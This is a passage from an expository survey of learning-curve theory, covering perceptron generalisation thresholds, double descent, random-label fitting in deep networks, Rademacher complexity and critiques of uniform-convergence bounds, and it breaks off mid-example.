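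Gardner and Derrida had obtained the threshold for real-valued inputs before Haussler and colleagues' work. For inputs of ±1, *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* gave a proof at 2.0821 and numerical evidence for ratios down to 1.5. Lyuu and Rivin then showed that the expected number of wrong survivors shrinks as 2^(−c√N), for some constant c, above a ratio of 1.448 and grows exponentially at or below it, so no refinement of the plain average can prove a threshold below 1.448. They checked this change in behaviour numerically for networks with up to 1,000,002 weights. Haussler and colleagues added a bound on the whole curve, similar in shape to the curves from simulations and replica calculations. They also cite exhaustive computer enumerations with up to 32 weights, which are consistent with the replica value of 1.245.

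#### The ring of survivors

Below α = 1.448, the two curves also cross on the left side of the hump. Between zero error and this crossing, the penalty again exceeds the entropy, so no student that close to the teacher survives except the teacher itself. All the other survivors have errors between 8.5 and 50 per cent at α = 1, and between 19 and 32 per cent at α = 1.4.

This inner edge is evidence about the real learning curve, not just a bound. With fewer than N examples, a learner has almost no chance of identifying a random teacher, and with more than 1.448N, only the teacher fits them all. In between, no student that fits the examples has an error above zero but below 8.5 per cent. In nearly every run of a large network, a single example must therefore take the learner from an error of more than 8 per cent to zero. The argument does not establish where between N and 1.448N this drop occurs,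 and if its position varied from run to run, the average curve could still fall gradually.

### Other entropy curves and a matching lower bound

Haussler and colleagues drew the learning curves for several invented entropy functions. If a hump has a substantial tail near zero error, the crossing first moves smoothly over the top of the hump, then jumps from just left of the peak into the tail. The error drops suddenly at the jump and declines slowly afterwards. Two humps can produce two jumps, with a slow decline between them.

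A small hump between two larger ones may have no effect. Any sample large enough to eliminate the students under the right-hand hump will already have eliminated those under the middle one. Haussler and colleagues call this shadowing. An error level can thus contain exponentially many students without affecting the learning curve.

To show that such curves are not just artefacts of the method, they constructed function classes that have them. The target function always outputs 0. For each error level ε, the class contains 2^(N·s(ε)) functions, with s now in bits, that output 0 except on a fraction 2ε of the inputs. On that part, each function computes a different parity, meaning that it outputs 1 when an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Each parity is 1 on half of that part, so the function's overall error is ε.

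Only the roughly 2εαN examples from this part can eliminate any of these functions. Eliminating 2^(N·s(ε)) parities takes about N·s(ε) examples, because each example rules out roughly half of those that remain. So as long as 2αε is at most s(ε), some functions with error ε survive with a probability that doesn't vanish as N grows.

In the same units, the upper bound uses −α·log₂(1−ε) instead of 2αε. For errors up to one half, the corresponding values of α differ by a factor of at most 1.39. The bound is therefore close to the best possible for someone who knows only the entropy function, just as the VC bound is for someone who knows only d.

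### Ten examples instead of a thousand

One can work out the true learning curve exactly for conjunctions, which are logical rules of the form "answer yes if inputs 3, 8 and 20 are all on". With N on-off inputs there are 2^N conjunctions, one for each set of inputs that a rule could require.

If the target always answers yes and the inputs are random, every example is a yes and eliminates all conjunctions that require an input that is off in that example. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining candidate inputs, so none are left after roughly log₂N examples, or 10 for N = 1,000 and 20 for N = 1,000,000.

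The jump is sharp on that scale. With a million inputs, 10 examples leave about 977 candidates besides the target, and a conjunction of all of them is wrong almost every time. Thirty examples leave an average of 0.001, so usually only the target remains. The error-shell bound predicts this transition correctly if the data is measured in units of log N instead of N. The finite-class and VC bounds also predict perfect learning, because the smallest nonzero error is ½, but only after a number of examples proportional to N.

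The curve has a different shape if the target function is always false, even with the same class and input distribution. A conjunction of i inputs now has an error of 2^(−i), so long conjunctions are almost always right and random examples rarely rule them out. If α is the number of examples divided by log N, the bound declines only as (ln α)/α, without a jump. In the binary perceptron, however, every teacher has the same number of hypotheses at each level of error. A theory of learning curves may therefore have to account for the target as well as the input distribution, although the target is unknown in practice.

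### A small unavoidable error removes the predicted jump

If no student matches the teacher, the learner picks one with the fewest training errors. A poor student can now survive by luck, if the sample happens to be unkind to the best one. Let ε_min be the error of the best student. Haussler and colleagues proved that a student with error ε survives with probability at most

(1 − (√ε − √ε_min)²)^P.

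For ε = 4 per cent and ε_min = 1 per cent, the term in the inner brackets is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. If the rule were realisable, the square would be 0.04, so in this example the unavoidable error can quadruple the data needed to rule out the student.

If only the number of students is taken into account, this inequality bounds the excess error by 2√(ε_min·L/P) + L/P, where L is essentially ln|F|. The bound combines the two classical rates, falling as 1/P with few examples, when the second term dominates, and as 1/√P once the first term becomes larger. For 2^N students and ε_min = 1 per cent, the change comes at about 17 examples per weight.

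To study the jump, Haussler and colleagues set all the teacher's weights to +1 and required at least a small share of the student's to be −1, which gives the student an unavoidable error, ε_min. This removes the part of the entropy hump to the left of ε_min and leaves the rest unchanged. With ε_min = 0.5 per cent, the predicted jump moves from 1.448 to 2.063 examples per weight (α). The jump shrinks to zero when ε_min reaches 1.224 per cent, at α = 2.659, and for larger ε_min the bound is smooth. Fewer than four wrong weights in 10,000 are enough to produce an error of 1.224 per cent.

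In a second version, noise in the inputs makes the rule unlearnable, and the predicted jump vanishes when the unavoidable error, ε_min, reaches 1.969 per cent. Overlap and error are related in the same way in Sporre's perceptron with hidden inputs, but there the high-temperature theory predicts a jump until the unavoidable error reaches about 8.5 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the high-temperature theory describes a very noisy learner and the upper bound applies to one that minimises training error. But the loss of a jump from an upper bound is weak evidence that the true curve is smooth.

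The noisy-input model also shows how much a predicted rate depends on what one puts into the analysis. Haussler and colleagues calculated the decline of the excess error four ways, according to whether they used the shells and whether they used how often a student disagrees with the best student:

| | Number of students alone | Error shells |
|---|---|---|
| Crude limit on disagreement | α^(−1/2) | (ln α)/α |
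| Disagreement calculated for this model | α^(−2/3) | ((ln α)/α)² |

Disagreement matters because a student that almost always gives the same answers as the best student has few chances to outperform it by luck. All four bounds are correct and describe the same learner on the same data.

Haussler and colleagues also used these two ingredients to derive a general rule for the end of the curve. The rule depends on the product of the entropy at a small excess error Δ and the probability of disagreement with the best student. If this product shrinks faster than Δ², the bound jumps to the best possible error, and if it shrinks more slowly, the bound declines as a power of α. Ignoring logarithms, the product is of order Δ³ for the noiseless binary perceptron and Δ^(3/2) for the noisy one.

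### Why uniform bounds contain no jump

The worst distribution depends on the sample size. If the class can label N inputs in every possible way and examples are drawn from them with equal probability, a learner has not yet seen a fraction e^(−α) of the inputs. It can only guess their labels, so its error is ½·e^(−α), which is 0.002 per cent at α = 10. If one input instead has 90 per cent of the probability and the others share the rest, the error at α = 10 is 1.8 per cent, because many of the others are still unseen. Choosing the split that maximises the error at each α gives 0.18/α. Each of these distributions has an exponential learning curve, and 0.18/α is their upper envelope in the sense of Bousquet and colleagues. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) treats this as a fundamental reason why distribution-free bounds fail to capture the behaviour of learning curves.

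A distribution-free bound also can't use the error shells, since their sizes depend on the distribution. In the binary perceptron at α = 1.448, the finite-class bound is calculated as if all 2^N students had an error of 38 per cent. With 1,000 weights, only about one student in 10^30 has an error that low. The others have errors close to 50 per cent and are ruled out much sooner, so the true number of survivors collapses while the bound is still high.

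Bottou (2014) lists further steps in the VC proof that loosen the bound. One is the union bound, which is reasonably accurate for independent, low-probability events, but the events in the proof may not be independent or improbable. In the binary perceptron, the union bound is the remaining weakness of the shell method and accounts for the difference between 1.448 and 1.245.

Learning theorists also usually hold the class fixed while the number of examples grows, whereas a jump in the strict sense exists only in the thermodynamic limit. In that limit, the standard VC bound for learners that fit their data becomes (2/α)·log₂(2eα), where α is the number of examples per unit of VC dimension. The bound is still smooth, and it exceeds 100 per cent up to about α = 12, the range in which Kowalczyk and colleagues call the VC bounds void. It stays above 50 per cent until about α = 29.

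The VC dimension can't distinguish a perceptron whose learning curve jumps from one whose curve doesn't. Mertens (1996), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the Ising-perceptron*, notes that with real-valued inputs the VC dimension is N whether the weights are binary or continuous. Any formula that contains only d and P must therefore give both networks the same curve.

The VC dimension is harder to find when the inputs are ±1. Mertens used exhaustive search to obtain values of 4 for N = 5 and 7 for both N = 7 and N = 9. Partial searches up to N = 31 gave values well above N/2 but no clear trend. The replica method helps little because it calculates typical quantities, whereas the VC dimension depends on the most favourable set of inputs, however rare.

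### What learning theorists could answer

The curves in this section are all consistent with VC theory, whose bounds lie above them and are nearly the best possible when the distribution is unknown. *Lower bounds in pattern recognition and learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) is one of the papers that supplied the matching lower bounds. Aubin and colleagues argue that the uniform bound, which falls as 1/√α, is tight even for the continuous-weight perceptron with a simple input distribution, because the least-squares learner's error falls at this rate. They attribute the bound's failure to describe the faster rates of better learners to the fact that it must cover every student.

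The shell theory is also hard to apply, because finding s(ε) requires knowing the input distribution and sometimes the target, which practitioners rarely do. Haussler and colleagues called their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive" for this reason. They also warned that their bound can drop suddenly without a sudden drop in the error of any actual learner. For the binary perceptron and the conjunctions, there are separate arguments that the error does drop suddenly, but a new problem would need its own argument.

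For infinite classes the union bound diverges, so the method can't be applied directly. Haussler and colleagues proposed replacing the class with a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every function in the class is within a small distance γ of one of them. A smaller γ lowers the unavoidable error but requires more representatives, so the best choice of γ depends on the sample size. Haussler and colleagues did not work this out for a particular network, partly because they knew of no natural infinite class whose learning curve didn't follow a power law. Replica calculations for committee machines with continuous weights had already produced curves that didn't, though without a proof.

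Kowalczyk and colleagues showed that error shells can also be used within VC theory. They grouped the possible patterns of mistakes on a sample by the number of mistakes, and proved one inequality that contains both the VC bound and the union bound as special cases. It therefore also yields the transition at 1.448. By varying a single parameter, which describes how the patterns are distributed over the shells, they obtained bounds that range from a gradual 1/P decline to a sudden drop. In *MLP Can Provably Generalize Much Better than VC-bounds Indicate*, Kowalczyk and Ferra studied worst-case curves for multilayer networks with threshold units and a particular class of input distributions. These results suggest that the classical bounds lack information about the distribution, and that the techniques of learning theory can use this information when it is available.

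Experiments on trained networks supported both sides in part. In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) found that in some cases the error approached zero exponentially, much faster than the bound. In others it fell as 1/P, with a constant closely related to the one in the bound. In their statistical theories, Tishby and others had suggested that exponential decline could result from a gap between perfect performance and the next best achievable error. Cohn and Tesauro looked for this gap in the exponential cases and found no evidence of it.

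## The error peak where a model just fits its data (1989–2026)

The learning curves described so far fall as examples are added, or stay level for a while. In the linear perceptron, one of the simplest networks, the error can instead rise with more data, and rise without limit as the number of examples approaches the number of weights. The linear perceptron, which statisticians call linear regression, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs rather than just the sign of that sum.

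### Without noise, N examples are enough

In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, Krogh and Hertz followed such a student through training. A linear teacher with N weights labels P random inputs. The student's weights start at zero, and gradient descent lowers its squared training error in small steps. The generalisation error here is the average squared difference between the teacher's and student's outputs on fresh inputs, scaled so that a student with zero weights has an error of 1.

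The training error is a quadratic function of the weights, so its graph is a bowl. Along each principal axis of the bowl, the difference between student and teacher shrinks as e^(−kt), where t is the training time and k is the curvature along that axis. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of an N × N matrix. Each entry of the matrix is the product of two input components, summed over the examples and divided by N.

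If there are fewer examples than weights, the examples span only P directions. The bowl is flat (k = 0) along the other N − P, and the student never moves in those directions, so it misses a share 1 − α of the teacher and its error ends at 1 − α. From α = 1 onwards there are no flat directions and the error goes to zero, because N equations determine N unknowns. Each label is a real number, so one per weight is enough, whereas the binary perceptron, with at most one bit per label, needed 1.245 labels per weight.

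The transition also affects training time. For large N, the nonzero curvatures lie between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)², so the slowest direction takes a time of about 1/(1 − √α)² to learn. This time is 5.8 at α = 2 and 420 at α = 1.1, and it diverges at α = 1, which physicists call critical slowing down. At α = 1 the error falls only as 1/√t, so halving the error takes four times the training time.

Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991) also calculated learning times from these curvatures in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*. Each pass through the data takes longer when there are more examples, so in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* they estimated the total training time as α·(1 + √α)²/(1 − √α)². This is infinite at α = 1, falls to a minimum at α = 5.83 and then rises again. In their simulations with 100 inputs, training time had a clear maximum at α = 1 and a minimum between 4 and 5.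 The error has no such peak here because the labels are free of noise.

### Small curvatures amplify noise

Krogh and Hertz found that the transition is very sensitive to noise. When they added noise to the weight updates, the resulting error was proportional to 1/(α − 1) just above the threshold. Noise in the labels has the same effect.

1. Suppose each label contains an independent random error with variance σ². Together, these errors push the student along each axis with a force of variance σ²k.
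2. The student moves until the slope of the bowl balances the push, which happens at a distance of push/k. The average squared distance is σ²k/k², or σ²/k.
3. Average σ²/k over all N axes. For α above 1, the average of 1/k is 1/(α − 1). Below 1, only the P curved axes contribute. The nonzero eigenvalues stay the same if examples and inputs swap roles, and the contribution is α/(1 − α).

When k is small, the training inputs hardly vary along that axis, so the student must change its weights a lot to fit a small error in the labels. New inputs vary along that axis as much as along any other, so the large, wrong weight makes the student's predictions for them inaccurate.

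With the part of the teacher that the student misses, the final error is

ε = σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1,

ε = (1 − α) + σ²·α/(1 − α) for α < 1.

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues proved the limits for independent inputs from a wide class of distributions. They also obtained the same limits for inputs produced by a layer of random hidden units, if the activation function has no linear part. Below α = 1, many students fit the data exactly, and the formula applies to the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

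The table uses σ² = 0.2, a fifth of the variance of the teacher's output. The errors leave out the noise in the test labels, which no student can predict. The last column is for a student trained with a penalty on large weights, explained below.

| Parameters per example | Examples per parameter (α) | Missed part of the teacher | Noise | Total error | Total with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
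| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For a student with 1,000 weights, increasing the number of examples from 500 to about 900 triples the error. The error is then twice that of a student that always outputs zero.

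### A penalty on large weights removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training error, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Neural-network researchers call it weight decay, because it shrinks every weight a little at each step. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, calculated its effect on a student with noisy labels. The penalty adds λ to every curvature and pulls the student towards zero, so the average squared error along an axis becomes

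(λ² + σ²k)/(k + λ)².

The λ² term is the part of the teacher lost to the penalty's pull, and the σ²k term is the noise. Without a penalty the noise contributes σ²/k, which grows without limit as k approaches zero, but a penalty caps the contribution at σ²/(4λ). At α = 1 in the example above, the error is infinite without a penalty, 9.9 with a penalty of 0.0001, 0.95 with 0.01, and 0.36 with 0.2. A penalty of 1 is too strong and gives 0.48.

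Krogh and Hertz found that, for any number of examples, the best λ is the noise variance divided by the teacher's mean squared weight. This ratio is σ² here, so the error along an axis is σ²/(k + σ²). Another example can't lower any of the curvatures, so it can't raise this error, and the learning curve falls without a peak. In practice the noise variance is unknown, but one can choose the λ that gives the lowest error when each example is predicted by a student trained on all the others. Hastie and colleagues proved that this choice does as well as the best λ in the limit of large networks.

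Krogh and Hertz also tried weight decay on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English words. Their network had about 8,400 weights and one hidden layer, and they trained it on 400 to 5,000 words. Weight decay clearly lowered its squared error on new words. The share of wrong phonemes also fell, though by less.

### Double descent and its prehistory

A learning curve plots a fixed network's error against the number of examples. Plotting error against the number of parameters, with the examples fixed, gives what Viering and Loog call a feature curve. Both curves cross the threshold where the model just fits its data, but in opposite directions.

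In 2019 the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues published curves of test error against model size for several methods, including two-layer networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). As the models grew, the error fell, then rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then fell again. They named this shape double descent.

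Textbooks had taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. A model with too few parameters can't express the rule (bias), and one with too many fits the noise in its sample (variance). On this view the best size lies in between, and an exact fit to the training data was a sign that the model was too large. Krogh and Hertz had themselves argued that one shouldn't expect good generalisation with fewer examples than weights, in line with the "folk-lore" of the time. The forum post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* called double descent "one of the most interesting and surprising recent results" about modern machine learning, and credited Belkin and colleagues with discovering it.

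The peak was already thirty years old, as Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to the journal that had published Belkin's paper. They traced the first experimental demonstration to Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, who trained linear classifiers on artificial data in 1989. In 1990 Opper and three other physicists gave the first theoretical result, showing that for large networks the error falls as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000 the pattern-recognition researcher Robert Duin showed feature curves on real data that look much like Belkin's.

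These early classifiers fitted a linear function to labels of +1 and −1 by least squares, then took the sign of the output. Their error peaks even if every label is correct, because a linear function can't reproduce a sign exactly and the part it can't reproduce acts as noise. If a perceptron supplies the labels, the reasoning above gives an error rate of 34 per cent at α = 0.5, 50 per cent at α = 1 and 21 per cent at α = 2, so at the threshold (α = 1) the classifier does no better than chance. *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989) had already related the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues, which is essentially the modern explanation.

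Loog and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier at α = 1 by adding purely random inputs. The extra inputs carry no information, but they change α and so move the classifier away from the threshold. The peak also depends on the training method. The maximum-margin perceptron and the closely related linear support vector machine have no peak in the studies the letter reviews.

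#### Why more parameters can help

The table above shows a peak but only one useful descent. The error is lowest with the fewest parameters because the teacher there has exactly the same inputs as the student. The error can fall before the peak only if a small student misses part of the signal. Hastie and colleagues therefore gave the teacher inputs that the student lacks, and added more of them to the student as it grew. In one of their examples, the share of the signal that the student misses is 1/(1 + γ)², where γ is the number of parameters per example.

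With σ² = 0.2 again, the error of the student without a penalty then falls from 1 to 0.92 at γ = 0.2, rises to infinity at γ = 1, and falls to its minimum of 0.82 near γ = 2.75, so the best size is now beyond the threshold. With the best penalty, however, the error is lowest close to γ = 1, where the student without a penalty does worst, at about 0.65. A peak at the threshold is therefore no reason to avoid models of that size if one can tune the penalty.

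In both examples the error climbs back towards 1 as γ grows further, so neither explains why very large networks work well. Hastie and colleagues found a linear model in which the error keeps falling beyond the threshold. Each input is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, and the teacher's output depends only on those variables, so adding inputs averages out the measurement noise. The best penalty shrinks to zero when there are many more parameters than examples, because the measurement noise already has the effect of a penalty. The model is a plausible picture of real data such as images, whose pixels are far from independent. Its link to neural networks is looser, since a linear model approximates a network only while training barely changes the network's weights.

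### A transition without competing states

In the thermodynamic limit, the linear perceptron's error shows signs of a phase transition at α = 1. The formula for the error changes there, and the training time diverges as a power of the distance from the threshold. Without noise, the transition is continuous, since the error reaches zero with a kink but no jump. With noise, the error diverges as α approaches 1 from either side. Some physicists compare the threshold to jamming, in which loose grains lock together when packed densely enough. In this comparison, the requirement to fit every example exactly corresponds to the mechanical constraints on the grains.

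The jump in the binary perceptron has a different cause. A poor state competes with the perfect one, and a barrier separates them. The linear student's training error has a single valley, with either one lowest point or a flat floor, so there is no barrier to cross and learning slows down less. With N = 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, the slowest direction takes a time of order N², about a million. For the binary student at high temperature, the factor at the crossing was about 10^24.

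If the teacher's weights are normally distributed, ridge regression with the best penalty is the Bayes-optimal learner, and its learning curve is smooth for any nonzero label noise. The peak is therefore a fault of the learner, since the same examples support much better predictions. The binary perceptron's jump, by contrast, remains even for the best possible learner.

If the inputs are normally distributed, the average error is infinite in a network of any finite size when P is within one of N, because a training set occasionally has an almost flat direction. A typical run has a finite error of order σ²N, or hundreds in the example with 1,000 weights.

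### The threshold as broken ergodicity

In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) revisited the linear perceptron and described α = 1 as the point where the training dynamics change. Their student learns by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random subset of the examples at each step. They analysed it with dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the N interacting weights with one typical weight that depends on its own past values and a random force.

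If the student's weights are given a small kick during training, its effect eventually dies away when there are more examples than weights. With fewer examples, training doesn't correct changes along the flat directions, so a share 1 − α of the kick remains permanently, which is half of it at two weights per example. Physicists say that ergodicity is broken when a system can't explore all its states and so keeps a trace of where it started. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which relates a system's random fluctuations in equilibrium to its response to a push, holds above α = 1 and fails below. Li and Goldenfeld compare the lasting share of the kick to the current in a superconductor, which keeps flowing without a voltage.

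The starting weights therefore affect the final error. If their mean square is w₀², the missed part of the teacher grows from 1 − α to (1 − α)(1 + w₀²). Krogh and Hertz had already derived this expression for noiseless labels in their first paper. The newer work also fully describes the behaviour near the threshold with noisy labels. The error there grows as the inverse of the distance from the threshold, and the training time grows as the inverse square of that distance. Exactly at the threshold, the error keeps growing as √t.

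After a suitable rescaling, the error curves for different ratios and training times fall onto a single curve, and simulations with 10,000 examples agree with it. A weak penalty λ turns the divergence into a finite peak, much as a magnetic field smooths the phase transition of a magnet. The height of the peak is then proportional to 1/√λ, so raising λ a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, lowered the error about tenfold in the example above.

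The title's claim that broken ergodicity leads to generalisation is harder to accept as it stands. Label noise can't move the student along the flat directions, but the student also learns nothing about the teacher along them. The second descent comes entirely from the falling noise term, while the missed part of the teacher grows with every added parameter. In the table, the total error rises again from 0.70 at two parameters per example to 0.85 at five. Li and Goldenfeld think the same kind of transition probably occurs in other architectures, possibly with different exponents, but they know of no demonstration that the behaviour near the threshold is universal. Their calculation covers linear regression with independent inputs, where a very large student ends up no better than one that always outputs zero.

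## Deep networks reopen the dispute over uniform convergence (since 2016)

A linear student with more weights than examples can fit any labels exactly and may still predict fairly well. The image-recognition networks of the 2010s could do the same, often with a million or more weights for 50,000 training images. Classical bounds gave no guarantee for networks of this size, yet the networks worked well on new images. Many theorists hoped for a measure of capacity that would show these networks to be simpler than their weight counts suggested. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that no such measure can succeed if it ignores the labels.

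### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. Although the random labels had no relation to the images, the networks fitted them almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The table gives their results for networks trained without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

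| Network | Weights | True labels: accuracy on new images | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

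Replacing the images with random pixels did not change the fit. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

Any bound on the generalisation gap (generalisation error minus training error) that doesn't depend on the labels must also hold for the random labels, where the gap for Inception is 90 percentage points. Such a bound therefore can't be lower than 90 points for the true labels, where the gap is 14 points. This rules out useful bounds from the VC dimension of the whole class and from uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change the learner's predictions, because neither depends on the labels.

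Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2P + d weights can memorise any labels on P distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction uses d weights to project the inputs to distinct points on a line. It then gives each input its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that input's position. Going from left to right, it sets each unit's output weight so that the network's output matches the label of that unit's input. This leaves the outputs for earlier inputs unchanged, because the unit is off for them.

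Explicit regularisation only partly explains why some networks generalise better than others. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights raised Inception's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 86 to 89 per cent, but some networks still fitted random labels with the weight penalty. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small gap between training and test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from this experiment, and observes that the learning algorithm generalises well even though it is not restricted to a simple class of models.

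### Label noise as a move across a phase boundary

Physicists already knew from Gardner's storage problem that networks could fit random labels. Within a year, Martin and Mahoney agreed in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* that generalisation needed rethinking, but argued that this should start with the statistical mechanics of the 1980s and 1990s. They treated a deep network as a black box with two control parameters.

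The first is an effective load, α = (P − P_rand)/N, where P is the number of training examples, P_rand is the number of those with randomised labels, and N is the network's effective capacity. Randomising labels lowers α because fewer examples carry information about the rule while the capacity stays the same. The second is an effective temperature, which falls as training goes on, so stopping early leaves it higher.

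In the plane of these two parameters, a boundary separates a phase in which the network generalises well from one in which it fits its training examples but predicts new ones badly. A well-trained network starts in the first phase. Randomising enough of the training labels moves it into the second, and changing the number of training steps can move it back. Above a critical temperature there may be no boundary, in which case the error changes smoothly.

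Martin and Mahoney call this explanation qualitative. Their phase diagrams are sketches, and they don't calculate where the boundary lies for any deep network. They infer that the boundary exists because there are jumps in the learning curves of committee machines, parity machines and a perceptron whose output changes sign three times as its weighted sum grows. They conjecture that "every" deep network (their quotation marks) behaves similarly.

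The experiments that prompted the model give this conjecture little support. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR10 labels, the error on new images rose steadily towards 90 per cent, with no sudden step. That curve is consistent with either a blurred transition or no transition. Under the model's definition of load, randomising 10 per cent of the labels lowers α by only 10 per cent, so the network would cross the boundary only if it were already close to it.

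Martin and Mahoney also say that early stopping is the only control with a substantial regularising effect. But with true labels, Zhang and colleagues found that early stopping had no benefit on CIFAR10, and that on ImageNet it could have raised accuracy from 59.8 to at most 63.2 per cent. Training on randomly altered copies of the images raised ImageNet accuracy to 73 per cent. Early stopping may matter more when labels are noisy, as the model assumes they are.

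Their argument about limits is stronger. Practitioners build larger networks when they have more data, so a theory in which P and N grow together is closer to practice than one that fixes the class and lets P grow. The same choice of limit comes up in later replies defending uniform convergence.

### Rademacher complexity is a ground-state energy

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is almost a direct measurement of a quantity that learning theorists already used. To find the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions with outputs ±1, take P random inputs and label each by a coin toss. Find the function in the class that agrees with the most labels, and subtract its share of wrong answers from its share of right ones. The average over inputs and coin tosses is the Rademacher complexity:

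𝓡 = ⟨max over f of (1/P)·Σ y_μ·f(x_μ)⟩,

where y_μ is the coin toss for input x_μ. It is 1 if the class can fit every random labelling and close to 0 if it can do little better than guess. With high probability, no function in the class has a generalisation gap larger than 𝓡 plus a term of order 1/√P. This improves on the VC dimension because 𝓡 depends on the input distribution, but 𝓡 still takes no account of the true labels.

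Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, pointed out that physicists had been calculating the same quantity for decades. The ground-state energy is the smallest number of training errors that any student can achieve. For random labels, its value per weight is

e = (α/2)·(1 − 𝓡).

Replica calculations of the ground state therefore give the value of the Rademacher complexity, whereas learning theorists usually have only a bound on it. Up to the storage capacity, which is α = 2 for the continuous-weight perceptron and 0.83 for the binary one, some student fits all the random labels, so e = 0 and 𝓡 = 1. Beyond the capacity, 𝓡 falls, scaling as 1/√α for large α in both cases. Abbara and colleagues proved this rate for continuous weights by bounding 𝓡 above with the VC dimension and below with Hebb's rule.

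With 100 examples per weight (α = 100), Hebb's rule gets about 54 per cent of random labels right, so 𝓡 is at least 0.08. The Gibbs learner's error in the teacher-student model at this α is 0.0062, at least thirteen times smaller than this bound. With binary weights, taking the sign of each Hebb weight gets about 71 per cent of random labels right at α = 2, so 𝓡 is at least 0.43, but a student that fits the teacher's labels has zero error above α = 1.245.

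The Rademacher complexity 𝓡 of the binary perceptron has a transition at 0.83, where students can no longer memorise random labels. Because the definition of 𝓡 does not involve the teacher, there is no transition at 1.245, where students identify the teacher.

Learning theory also gave physicists a way to check their replica calculations. The proven 1/√α law determines how the ground-state energy grows at large α. Abbara and colleagues found that the replica-symmetric solution for the continuous-weight perceptron incorrectly gives α^(−1/3), while solutions with replica symmetry breaking give the right power.

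For a fully connected committee machine with K hidden units, they expected 𝓡 to stay at 1 until the number of examples per input reaches the order of K√(ln K). The teacher-student error already falls substantially once that number is much larger than K, so there should be a range in which the student generalises but the bound is vacuous. This range is narrow for any realistic network, since √(ln K) is only about 2 for 100 hidden units and 3 for 8,000. The difference in rates at large α, where the bound falls as 1/√α and the error as 1/α, matters more in practice.

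### Uniform convergence over the smallest possible class

Most theorists concluded from the random-label experiment that they should stop bounding the generalisation gap over every function a network can represent. Gradient descent reaches only some of these functions, perhaps those with small weights in some sense, and a bound over that subset might be useful. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) began by checking how such bounds change as the training set grows.

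Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks of depth five and width 1,024 on handwritten digits from MNIST, using one example per step of gradient descent. As the number of training examples P increased, the error on new digits fell roughly as P^(−0.43), but two prominent bounds on that error grew at least as fast as P^(0.68). With 16 times as much data, the error falls to less than a third and the bounds become more than six times larger. The bounds depend on the size of the weights and their distance from their initial values, both of which grow with P. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with P.

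A better measure of weight size might repair this, so Nagarajan and Kolter asked how good any uniform-convergence bound could be. They considered collections of possible training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ. For each collection, they kept only the hypotheses that the algorithm outputs on its training sets, then took the largest difference between generalisation error and training error over every pairing of a kept hypothesis with a training set from the collection. The smallest such difference over all collections is the tightest uniform-convergence bound for that algorithm, because removing more hypotheses would exclude some that the algorithm outputs on those training sets.

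In their simplest example, each input has a few signal components that determine its label and D components of random noise. A linear classifier starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step per example. The numbers below are values of the label times the classifier's output, a product that is positive when the classifier is right.

1. On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(P/D). If D is 1,000 times P, this is about 1, and the classifier is wrong about 4 times in 100,000.
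2. On a training input, the noise contributes about +32, because the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise. The total is about 36, so the training error is zero.
3. Now reverse the noise components of every training input and keep the labels. The noise contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong.
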